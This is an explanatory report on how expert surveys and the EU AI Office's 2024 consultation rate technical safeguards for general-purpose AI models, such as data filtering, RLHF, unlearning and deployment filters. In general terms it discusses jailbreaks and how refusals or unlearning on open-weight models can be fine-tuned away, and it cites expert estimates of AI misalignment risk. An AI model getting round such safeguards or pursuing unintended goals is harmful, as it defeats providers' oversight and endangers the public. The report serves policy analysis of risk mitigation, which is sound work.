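# How experts rate technical measures for reducing the risks of general-purpose AI models

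## The measures being compared and what "effective" can mean

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code on request. This range of tasks makes their risks hard to identify, since one model may draft a school essay, rank job applicants unfairly and explain a step in making a nerve agent. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop such models and place them on the market, take technical measures against these harms by changing the data a model learns from, the model itself, or the software around it.

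There is still disagreement about which of these measures reduce risk the most. In 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, held a public consultation on this question, titled *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). The same year, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). To interpret the answers, readers need to know which models the respondents had in mind and exactly what they agreed to when they called a measure effective.

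### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Both inquiries took their terms from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems, however the provider releases it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for generality, which is hard to measure directly. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech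 does not count, even if its training took ten times that amount.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. A single unfair answer about one job applicant is not a systemic risk, though the same bias may well be one in a model that thousands of employers use.

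Under *Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. Engineers estimate a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

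A provider can contest the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model lags behind the leading models, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for removing the model from the class. In the European Commission's interpretation, a model with good filters still poses the systemic risk, and the filters count towards the provider's separate duty to mitigate it.

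The 10^25 threshold was already being questioned by the time the rules could be enforced. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes, second-hand, an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The 2024 survey respondents were thinking of a much smaller group of models. Uuk and colleagues gave them GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama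 3.1 405B as the likely examples.

### Where each measure acts

The first stage in making a model is data collection, in which the provider gathers text, images and other material, much of it from the web, and discards part of it. In pre-training, the model learns from the remaining data. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next token, and it picks up grammar, facts and skills in the process. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which teaches the model to follow some instructions and decline others. At deployment, the provider either keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets users send requests through an interface, or publishes them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

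These stages overlap because a provider often keeps fine-tuning a model after release. The Commission treats all such later work as part of one model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run. Most data selection therefore happens before the legal lifecycle starts. However, the AI Office listed data selection first when it asked in 2024 about measures "along the entire model lifecycle".

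The five kinds of measure in the table come from that list.

| Kind of measure | Stage | What it changes | Main target risks | Who could undo it behind an interface | Who could undo it on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection, cleaning and quality control | Before pre-training, and again before fine-tuning | What the model has the chance to learn | Weapons knowledge; bias | The provider; customers with fine-tuning access, if they have the missing material | Anyone who has the missing material and trains the model on it |
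| Model design for trustworthiness | Before and during training | The model's structure and training aims | Unreliable or unfair output; security flaws | The provider | Anyone able to rebuild or retrain the part in question |
| Fine-tuning with RLHF or Constitutional AI | After pre-training | Which answers the model tends to give | Harmful, biased or abusive answers | The provider; customers with fine-tuning access | Anyone who fine-tunes the model again |
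| Unlearning | Usually after pre-training | One specific piece of knowledge or ability | Weapons knowledge; cyberattack skills | The provider; possibly customers with fine-tuning access | Anyone who manages to train the ability back in |
| Deployment guardrails | In use | What passes between user and model, and who has access | Deliberate misuse | The provider | Anyone who runs the model without them |

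Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model towards answers that people prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare answers, which replaces much of the human feedback. Guardrails include filters on requests and answers, limits on what a model may do or who may fine-tune it, and monitoring so that users who misuse the model can be restricted.

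Undoing a measure differs from getting around it. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained or configured to refuse, works for one conversation and leaves the measure in place for everybody else. The provider may also notice the jailbreak and fix the weakness. Jailbreaks are often unnecessary with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can leave out the filter or train away the refusals without a provider watching, and can share the altered copy. In their comments, several of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed doubted that restrictions on fine-tuning were workable at all for open models, and expected people to get past unlearning by fine-tuning.

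All five kinds are technical measures. A governance measure is a rule, review, audit or report that acts on the provider's decisions, such as whistleblower protection or an outside audit before release. In the background note to its consultation, the European AI Office planned separate working groups for the two, one for technical risk mitigation and one for providers' internal risk management. The distinction is not always clear. The questionnaire listed "access control to tools" as a technical measure and know-your-customer checks, which also control access, as a governance measure.

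An audit does not change a model's parameters. It lowers risk only if someone acts on the findings, for example by delaying a release or fixing a filter that failed to block what it should. This matters when comparing ratings, because an expert who rates audits above filters may be expecting audits to lead to better filters.

### Abilities, tendencies and access

Suppose someone asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious and gets nothing useful back. The model may lack the information, it may have the information but refuse to give it, or it may have written an answer that a classifier (a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) blocked before it reached the user. These cases look much the same to the user, and the differences become apparent only when the user tries harder to get an answer.

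Data filtering and unlearning are meant to limit what a model is able to do. If they succeed, users can't extract dangerous knowledge by rewording their requests, because the model doesn't have it. But this is hard to achieve. Some of the surveyed experts warned that a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, and one warned that abilities do not separate cleanly, so removing one may damage related ones. Both measures also affect legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher loses access to the same knowledge as a would-be attacker.

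Fine-tuning with human feedback is meant to change what a model tends to do. Several experts called the result a superficial "mask" over unchanged abilities. That objection is serious for weapons knowledge but weaker for bias, where the tendency itself is the harm. If a model could produce a slur or an unfair ranking but reliably doesn't, the problem is fixed for most purposes.

Deployment guardrails limit what users can get from a model. A provider can adjust them within days and relax them for vetted users, both of which are harder with measures inside the model. Their value depends on the provider keeping control of the model. Guardrails also include capability restrictions, such as switching off web browsing, which limit what the product can do without changing the model. Model design does not fit into a single category in this scheme because the term covers reliability, fairness and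 security.

How a respondent rates a measure depends on which risk they have in mind. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Uuk and colleagues gave respondents the same definition. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make a curious novice less likely to get help but barely hinder a patient expert, who could cause more severe harm.

### Four questions that sound alike

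"Is this measure effective?" can stand for at least four questions, and the inquiries of 2024 did not all ask the same one.

- *Does it work?* Uuk and colleagues asked how far respondents agreed that a measure "would effectively reduce" each of four systemic risks.
- *By how much?* In a preliminary survey of 15 people, the same researchers asked how effective each measure was likely to be over the next five years. No measure got the top grade, "extremely effective", from a majority.
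- *Is it feasible?* In the main survey this was a separate answer option. Respondents were to choose "not feasible" if the scientific or technical understanding was too immature for a robust version of the measure.
- *Should providers have to adopt it?* The European AI Office came closest to this. It asked which measures providers "should" take to mitigate systemic risks effectively.

Experts can agree that a measure reduces risk and still think the reduction is small. For example, a hypothetical rule might require a biologist to read the model's answer to any question about pathogens and decide whether to release it. Of a hundred experts, ninety might agree that this reduces biological risk, since a careful reader catches things that a filter misses. The same ninety might estimate the reduction at 5 percent, because the people who worry them most would switch to an open-weight model.

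Whether experts rated the rule feasible would depend on how the word was defined. Nearly everyone would have to call it feasible as Uuk and colleagues defined the term, because it needs no scientific advance, even though no provider could hire enough biologists to read the answers as fast as users ask. Perhaps fifteen of the hundred would want the rule in law, since users would have to wait for answers and strangers would read their private questions. A headline could truthfully report either 90 percent support or 15 percent. Conversely, people may back a measure with a tiny effect because it costs almost nothing.

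Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law already demanded each measure, that providers carried it out well and that a capable authority supervised them, which excludes most practical obstacles. They also warned that agreeing that a measure is effective does not mean supporting its adoption. The AI Office's wording combines effectiveness with support for adoption, so respondents could disagree either because they think a measure is useless or because they think it is useful but too expensive.

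### Agreement scales and the people who answer

Both inquiries used agreement scales. Respondents read a statement and pick a point between disagreement and strong agreement, and the analyst reports the agreement rate, which is the share who agree somewhat or strongly. This rate does not distinguish weak agreement from strong. If a hundred experts all "somewhat agree" that a measure helps, its agreement rate is 100 percent. If 55 strongly agree about another measure, convinced that it would halve the risk, and 45 disagree, its rate is 55 percent. The first measure ranks higher even though no expert strongly agrees that it helps.

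Small choices in survey design also change the agreement rate. If 60 people agree, 20 are neutral or disagree, and 20 answer "I don't know", the rate is 60 percent with the last group in the total and 75 percent without it. People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, and the AI Office's scale offered two grades of agreement but only one of disagreement. For these reasons, the difference between two measures' rates on the same scale is more informative than either rate alone, and rates from different questionnaires are a poor basis for a single ranking.

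Who answers matters just as much. In an expert survey, the researchers decide whom to invite, for example by publications or reputation, and the result depends on that choice and on who replies. A public consultation is open to anyone with an interest in the matter. The AI Office invited model providers, companies that build on their models, rightsholders, civil society groups, academics and public authorities, and it welcomed partial replies. Many respondents to such consultations represent organisations that the rules will bind or protect. Consultations are therefore a good way to learn what the affected parties want and what they object to, but the percentages describe only those who responded.

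A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. The experts answer separately and usually anonymously, see the group's answers and often the reasons behind them, and may then revise their own. For example, an expert who overlooked an obvious way around a filter can learn of it from a colleague's comment before the final round. The answers usually converge, but it is hard to tell from the numbers alone whether the experts learned something or gave way to the majority. The AI Office and Uuk and colleagues instead had their respondents answer once, without seeing what the others had said.

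## The EU AI Office consultation of 2024

The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The AI Office wanted a Code of Practice to supply that detail, and held the consultation to gather material for the first draft. It also planned to use the replies for a template in which providers summarise their training data (European AI Office, 2024). Owners of copyrighted work had a strong interest in that template, and many replied.

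The consultation opened on 30 July 2024 and closed on 18 September, after the AI Office extended the deadline by eight days. It drew 427 submissions, which the European Commission rounds to "almost 430" in *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) and "over 430" in its *General FAQ*.

### Who answered

CEPIC (2024), a trade body for the picture industry, appears to have published the most detailed account of the respondents. Its director attended the online meeting on 30 September 2024 at which the AI Office presented its first results. CEPIC reported that 32 percent of respondents came from industry, 25 percent were rightsholders, 16 percent came from civil society and 13 percent from academia. That makes roughly 137, 107, 68 and 56 submissions. CEPIC did not say who made up the remaining 14 percent, but the form also had categories for public authorities and "others".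 At least half of the respondents represented startups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

Few of the replies came from the companies that the rules would bind, so the results mostly describe what others think providers should do. *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Gorwa's published exchange with the Commission about access to the replies, reports that the Commission had identified 22 submissions from providers of general-purpose AI models, or about 5 percent of the total. *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, a similar exchange by Veale, lists about 60 documents from other industry organisations and about 11 from public authorities.

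The number of respondents who rated the technical measures is also uncertain. The form began with a long part on transparency and copyright, and respondents such as picture agencies could fill in that part and skip the questions on systemic risk. CEPIC gave percentages for the technical measures but not the number of respondents who answered the question.

### Question 19

*Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024), the reply from the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, contains the full wording of the form. In question 19, the AI Office asked which technical measures providers should take, "in the current state of the art", to mitigate systemic risks effectively over a model's whole lifecycle. The question excluded cybersecurity protection. Respondents rated how far they agreed that providers should take each of eleven measures.

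| Measure, in the order of the form | Examples on the form | CEPIC's account of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Data selection, cleaning, quality control | 90 percent support |
| Model design and development for trustworthiness | Reliability, fairness, security | 90 percent support |
| Fine-tuning for trustworthiness and alignment | RLHF, Constitutional AI | A top priority, no figure |
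| Unlearning | Removing specific harmful capabilities | A top priority, no figure |
| Deployment guardrails | Filters, limits on capabilities and fine-tuning, restrictions after misuse | A top priority, no figure |
| Measures on architecture, components, tools or autonomy | None | Not mentioned |
| Detection and labelling of AI-generated or manipulated content | None | Not mentioned |
| Regular model updates | Security updates | A top priority, no figure |
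| Ongoing measurement of performance | None | A top priority, no figure |
| Identification and mitigation of misuse | None | A top priority, no figure |
| Access control to tools and levels of autonomy | None | Not mentioned |

The possible answers were "strongly agree", "somewhat agree", "neither agree nor disagree", "disagree" and "I don't know". Because there was only one option for disagreement, respondents who found a measure slightly wasteful had to give the same answer as those who found it dangerous. Respondents could also add their own measures and explain their answers in a comment box limited to 700 characters, or about a hundred words for all eleven measures together.

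The AI Office did not ask respondents which measure works best. They could answer "strongly agree" to all eleven items without contradicting themselves, because someone can think several measures should be used without having a view on which one prevents the most harm.

Some rows were also much easier to agree with than others. A respondent may well doubt that unlearning techniques work, but the row on model design describes a goal, "an appropriate level" of trustworthiness. To disagree with it, a respondent would have to argue that providers should not try to make their models suitably reliable, fair or secure. Several rows also overlap. Access to tools and the model's autonomy appear in two of them, and restrictions on users who misuse a model could fall under either guardrails or misuse.

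Finally, respondents gave each measure a single rating for all systemic risks. Earlier in the form, the AI Office had named seven such risks, including harmful bias, disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and had written that mitigation measures should fit the type of risk. But a respondent who believed that data cleaning helps a lot against bias and hardly at all against cyberattacks could say so only in the comment box. Uuk and colleagues avoided this problem in their expert survey by asking about each risk separately.

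### The results shown on 30 September 2024

The AI Office presented its initial results at the online meeting that opened work on the Code, which nearly 1,000 people attended. CEPIC reported that stakeholder groups broadly agreed on technical risk mitigation. Data governance and model design each had 90 percent support among respondents. CEPIC also listed fine-tuning, unlearning, deployment guardrails, regular updates, performance measurement and action against misuse among the top priorities, but didn't give their percentages.

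CEPIC lists the measures in the same order as the form, so their position probably doesn't reflect their scores. The list omits three of the eleven measures, those on architecture, labelling and access control. They may have scored lower, or CEPIC may have left them out to save space.

CEPIC's account is second-hand and contains some slips. It mentions over 1,000 written submissions in one paragraph and 427 respondents in another. It describes unlearning as a way to remove "problematic data", while the AI Office had asked about removing harmful capabilities. It also lists "use of publicly available content scraped from the internet" among the measures with 70 to 80 percent support. The form listed scraped content as one of several kinds of training data that a provider might have to mention in its public summary, so respondents who ticked it wanted providers to disclose scraping and were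 not endorsing it. These slips don't directly affect the two 90 percent figures, but they are a reason to treat those figures as approximate.

The European Commission promised in the consultation form to publish a summary based on aggregated data, and in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) it said the results would be published that autumn. Searches turn up no such summary, although the Commission may have posted one somewhere less visible. Without it, the order of the other nine measures is unknown. Support for unlearning, for example, could have been 88 percent or 65 percent.

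### Why 90 percent agreement cannot rank measures

Even the complete percentages might reveal little about which measures help most. When nearly everyone agrees with every statement, the agreement rates bunch near 100 percent and large differences of opinion don't show up, a problem survey researchers call a ceiling effect.

Suppose ten respondents privately score two measures from 0 (useless) to 10 (removes the risk entirely), and each ticks one of the two "agree" boxes for any measure they score 3 or higher.

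- Measure A gets 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7 and 2. Nine of ten respondents agree, and the average score is 7.3.
- Measure B gets 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. Nine of ten respondents agree, and the average score is 3.2.

Both measures have an agreement rate of 90 percent, though the respondents think A is more than twice as good as B. The share who *strongly* agree would show some of this difference. If respondents ticked "strongly agree" for any measure they scored 7 or higher, A would get 90 percent strong agreement and B would get zero. The AI Office collected this information, but CEPIC's figures do not separate strong agreement from weak.

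Small differences between measures also mean little when agreement rates are all close to the maximum. If all 427 respondents had answered question 19, nine people moving from "somewhat agree" to "neither" would have lowered a measure's rate by two percentage points, which could be enough to change its rank.

The mix of respondents matters for the same reason. Rightsholders have their own reason to support data governance, since careful selection of training data could keep unlicensed work out of it. If they made up a quarter of respondents and all agreed, about 87 percent of the others would also have to agree to produce the overall 90 percent (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 86.7 = 90). Rightsholders could therefore account for a lead of about three points over another measure, but not for the high level of support.

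The two figures do show that few respondents objected. At most about one in ten of those counted disagreed, stayed neutral or did not know, which would be surprising if many of them thought the measures harmful or impossible.

### Where providers and others disagreed

CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, a short news item on the same meeting, reports that providers and other stakeholders disagreed about disclosing training data sources and about stricter risk measures such as third-party audits. The other stakeholders wanted providers to disclose sources such as licensed and scraped content, while providers were less willing to give information about the open datasets they use.

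Industry groups made similar points in their submissions. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, supported model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses and limits. It warned that rigid transparency rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

Neither CADE nor CEPIC reported a comparable split over the technical measures. One likely reason is that large providers were already cleaning their data, fine-tuning their models and filtering requests in 2024, so they could support these measures without committing to much that was new. An audit, by contrast, lets outsiders judge how well a provider has carried them out.

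However, there were too few providers for the overall agreement rate to show whether they shared the majority's view. If all 22 had rejected a measure and the other 405 respondents had supported it, the rate would still have been 95 percent. CEPIC's remark that agreement was broad across groups is therefore more informative than the 90 percent figure, but CEPIC gave no breakdown to support it.

### What individual organisations wrote

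Several organisations published their submissions or summaries of them. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, criticised the rating tables most sharply and left them blank. It wrote that it did not know how to interpret options such as "somewhat agree", and that a single tick per measure left no room for the context and risk level of different models. This objection is reasonable, because a filter on questions about pathogens may be essential for a leading model and pointless for a weak one. The percentages exclude any respondents who, like CIPL, left the tables blank, however strong their views.

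In its written answers, CIPL also pointed out that providers may not know how customers use a model after release, and that their ability to monitor risks may differ between closed and open-source models. This limits any guardrail that depends on the provider noticing misuse. On autonomy, CIPL argued that a model can act on its surroundings only if someone connects it to a system that allows this. Some of the risk would then be the responsibility of the company that builds the system.

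Two other submissions dealt with data and bias, from different starting points. *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, pointed to biases, poor categories and offensive labels in AI datasets, and added that researchers rely on fewer and fewer datasets. Models that learn from the same flawed data are likely to make the same mistakes, so a person whom one system treats unfairly may be treated no better by another. On this view, quality control by one provider helps but does not fix the datasets that many models share.

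In *AI Office Consultation on Trustworthy general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2024), the Actuarial Association of Europe was more concerned with what a model's users need to know. It asked providers to state the conditions in which a model is known or suspected to make errors or produce untrustworthy output, and to summarise their data sources and what they had done about bias. An insurer that uses a model to help set prices could then check for the remaining bias itself. This approach assumes that technical measures will leave some faults in the model.

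The form also had an open question on how technical mitigation should take account of small providers and start-ups. The actuaries wanted governance duties to depend on a model's potential harm and market reach, whatever the provider's size. In its answer on risk assessment, CIPL similarly called for minimum technical standards for all providers, especially those whose products end up in larger companies' supply chains.

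Other respondents focused on other subjects. Homo Digitalis left the open answers on technical mitigation blank, including the comment box of question 19, but wrote at length about risk assessment, asking for clear benchmarks of unacceptable risk, independent outside assessors and publication of the results. *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models* (Bhatti, 2024), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, begins its recommendations with different levels of disclosure along the supply chain and consistency with existing sector-specific laws. The percentages give a tick beside "unlearning techniques" the same weight whether it came from someone who spent a few seconds on the question or someone who has spent years on the subject.

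### What the Commission has released

The AI Office told respondents on the form that it might publish all contributions. In January 2025, Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and the researcher Michael Veale separately used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for all the submissions. Both later settled for a small part of them.

Gorwa narrowed his request to the 22 submissions from providers, which would be the most useful for checking whether providers shared the majority's view of the technical measures. After several delays, the Commission sent him five attachments and then another fourteen. Some of these were probably covering letters.

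The Commission first told Veale, who had given a London address, that it no longer accepted requests from people outside the EU who were not EU citizens, but it processed his request anyway. He narrowed the request to 15 documents: 11 from public authorities, one more from a provider, and the submissions of DigitalEurope, Bruegel and the Center for Data Innovation. He received 16 attachments. Even if every attachment sent to the two men had been a separate submission, they would have had 35 of the 427, or about 8 percent.

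Veale also objected that the Commission had left out files respondents had uploaded with their forms. He listed eight documents with missing files and wrote that such files often contained the entire substance of a reply. The AI Office had provided a template for these uploads, so a respondent with a detailed view on unlearning or filters could well have put it there rather than in a 700-character box. Veale appealed in September 2025. His profile on the request website AsktheEU.org dates the Commission's latest response to 16 January 2026 and still lists the request as awaiting internal review.

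## Other surveys and forecasts of how much safeguards help

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts whether they agreed with statements about what the leading AI companies should do to reduce risk. Two newer studies asked for probabilities. In one, 272 experts estimated how likely various AI catastrophes are with and without extra mitigation. In the other, biologists and skilled forecasters estimated how much a package of safeguards would lower the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

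Unlike the 76 experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues, respondents in these three studies did not rate data filtering, unlearning and deployment filters against one another. But the studies do help show how large a reduction in risk experts expect, which agreement rates do not measure.

### What AI labs should do, according to 51 experts

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts in late April 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and 51 replied. They chose people for their knowledge and experience, judging by criteria such as publications and positions at relevant organisations. Nearly half of the respondents worked at "AGI labs", companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, which the researchers defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The label covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Most of the other respondents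 came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

The respondents rated up to 50 statements about what labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), and could also answer "I don't know". Half of them finished within 11 minutes, which is about 15 seconds per statement. On average, 85 percent agreed with each practice and fewer than 5 percent disagreed. The only practice without majority support was notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model.

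Most of the statements concern governance, such as audits, risk committees and background checks. These seven are the closest to technical measures:

| Practice | What labs should do | Agree | Strongly agree | Disagree | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety restrictions | Restrict who can use a powerful model, how they use it and whether it can reach the internet | 98% | 82% | 0% | 1.80 |
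| Monitoring | Closely monitor deployed systems, their uses and their effects | 98% | 78% | 2% | 1.75 |
| Alignment techniques | Use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques | 96% | 82% | 2% | 1.75 |
| Staged deployment | Begin with few users and applications, then expand | 92% | 49% | 4% | 1.33 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | Keep powerful models closed unless they can show that release is safe enough | 84% | 57% | 14% | 1.25 |
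| Model containment | Isolate models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example from all networks | 80% | 53% | 6% | 1.33 |
| API access | Strongly consider offering powerful models only through an interface | 76% | 45% | 8% | 1.19 |

The agreement rates at the top of the table are too close to rank, since one changed answer could tie alignment techniques with safety restrictions. The shares of respondents who strongly agree differ more. Staged deployment is four percentage points behind alignment techniques in overall agreement but 33 points behind in strong agreement.

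Wording probably explains part of the pattern. Respondents were asked to support "appropriate" safety restrictions, which leaves little to object to, while the statements on staged deployment and API access name specific ways to restrict a model. Schuett and colleagues suspected that support for these was lower because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. They also noted that labs only had to "consider" API access, and that firmer wording might have lowered its rating further. Excluding the four people who answered "I don't know" to the API access statement raises its agreement rate from 76 to 83 percent.

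Nearly all respondents wanted labs to restrict how people use powerful models, but one in seven disagreed that labs should keep such models closed until they can show that release is safe. These answers are in some tension, because labs cannot enforce most restrictions on an open-weight model. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but the respondents who disagreed may have valued open research more highly, or thought that the models of 2023 were too weak to need such a rule.

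The survey provides little evidence on the other measures. Its statement on alignment techniques covers RLHF, Constitutional AI and any other state-of-the-art technique. An expert who thinks RLHF only superficially hides a model's abilities could still strongly agree with it, since using the best available technique is better than using none. No statement covered unlearning or filtering training data, and neither was among the 50 additional practices that respondents suggested when asked what was missing. The closest suggestions were that labs disclose where their training data comes from and how they obtain it.

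### What the reviewers criticised

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two reviewers evaluate the survey. Both rated it highly but doubted that its sample and questions could support strong conclusions (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

One reviewer suspected that safety-minded people were overrepresented and noted that many respondents worked at the labs. The other noted that Schuett and colleagues had taken some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab employees may have been endorsing their own employers' policies.

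Lab employees in the survey agreed more on average across all 50 practices, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. But they rated the main technical measures about the same as other respondents did. Alignment techniques scored 1.72 among lab employees and 1.73 among everyone else, and monitoring scored slightly lower in the labs. Lab employees' answers therefore do not explain the high ratings of these two measures.

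Lab employees were less supportive than other respondents of measures that could make their employers lose a product. Pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities scored 1.36 among lab employees and 1.91 among the others, and API access scored 1.08 and 1.47. None of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about two dozen people in each group.

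However, this check doesn't show whether the respondents outside the labs were also unusually safety-minded. Schuett and colleagues conceded that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. An academic who works on AI safety with lab employees may share many of their assumptions.

The reviewers' other main objection was that respondents never had to weigh the measures against their drawbacks. The Unjournal quotes one reviewer asking whether respondents would still support outside audits or red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, if these significantly delayed a product. The objection also applies to technical measures. Many people who want safety restrictions might hesitate if told that a filter would also block one in fifty harmless medical questions.

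Schuett and colleagues expected this criticism and wrote that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement. They called this "a feature, not a bug" because broad support for a principle gives standard-setters a starting point. That is a fair defence if the aim is to draft a list of good practices. The result is less useful to a provider that has the resources for either better filters or a year of work on unlearning, but not both.

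The survey also gave no date by which labs should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the models of 2023 and others of much more capable ones. Someone could think model containment is unnecessary for GPT-4 but essential for a system that can attack computer networks on its own.

### How much mitigation could help: the Delphi study of 2025

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did not use the agreement scale to ask about risk. Their three-round Delphi study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some were invited, some came through colleagues, and some put themselves forward.

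Between rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew something about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to democratic institutions. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

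Saeri and colleagues defined the second scenario in that single sentence because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would steer the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledged that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One may have thought of better filters, for instance, and another of liability laws or a licensing system for developers.

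The expected severity of each of the 24 risks fell in the second scenario, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of risks with at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe dropped from 18 to 5, although no risk's chance fell below 5 percent. The table shows five of the risks that the experts considered most serious. The last column is calculated from the other two and rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

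| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 40% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | about 17% | 7% | 60% |

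On these figures, the experts expected that additional effort would prevent somewhat less than half of the catastrophes in most of these areas. This is a substantial effect, but smaller than near-unanimous support for safeguards might suggest.

The question made some reduction almost certain, because an expert who gave the same answer for both scenarios would have been claiming that cost-effective efforts achieve nothing. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than its appearance for every risk.

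The experts compared additional safeguards with business as usual, which in late 2025 already included fine-tuned models, filtered requests and some monitoring by the larger providers. The difference between the scenarios is therefore the expected benefit of adding safeguards to those already in use. Even an excellent filter would add nothing to that difference if every provider already used it, because it would lower the risk in both scenarios.

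The 60 percent reduction for competitive dynamics suggests that many experts were considering more than technical measures. This risk comes from companies or states rushing to release AI systems before their rivals do. Regulation or an agreement between the competitors might slow such a race, but a cleaner dataset or a stricter filter does little to slow it.

Saeri and colleagues offered three possible reasons why some risks showed larger reductions. The experts may have thought that mitigation works better against these risks, mitigation may already have been under way, or risks that started higher may have had more room to fall. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a larger reduction does not show that a risk is easier to mitigate.

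The probabilities may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues noted that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with strong forecasting records do, and that worried experts may have been more willing to take part. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths rather than one million. The relative reductions may be more reliable than the probabilities, because if an expert doubles every probability out of general pessimism, the ratio between the two scenarios stays the same.

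Saeri and colleagues argued that safeguards on the model itself, such as alignment techniques and filters on requests and answers, could in principle reduce several risks at once, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. They did not expect these safeguards to stop power from concentrating in a few companies, because that follows from market structure. The panel's ratings are consistent with this argument but do not test it, and Saeri and colleagues stated that they had not asked which mitigations work.

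For nearly all 24 risks, the experts assigned high or primary responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose models, and also to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is a reason to apply safeguards before a model reaches its users, but it does not help a developer decide whether to filter the training data or the model's answers.

### A forecast for one kind of catastrophe

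Experts can give more definite answers when the event and the safeguards are both specific. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Superforecasters are people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

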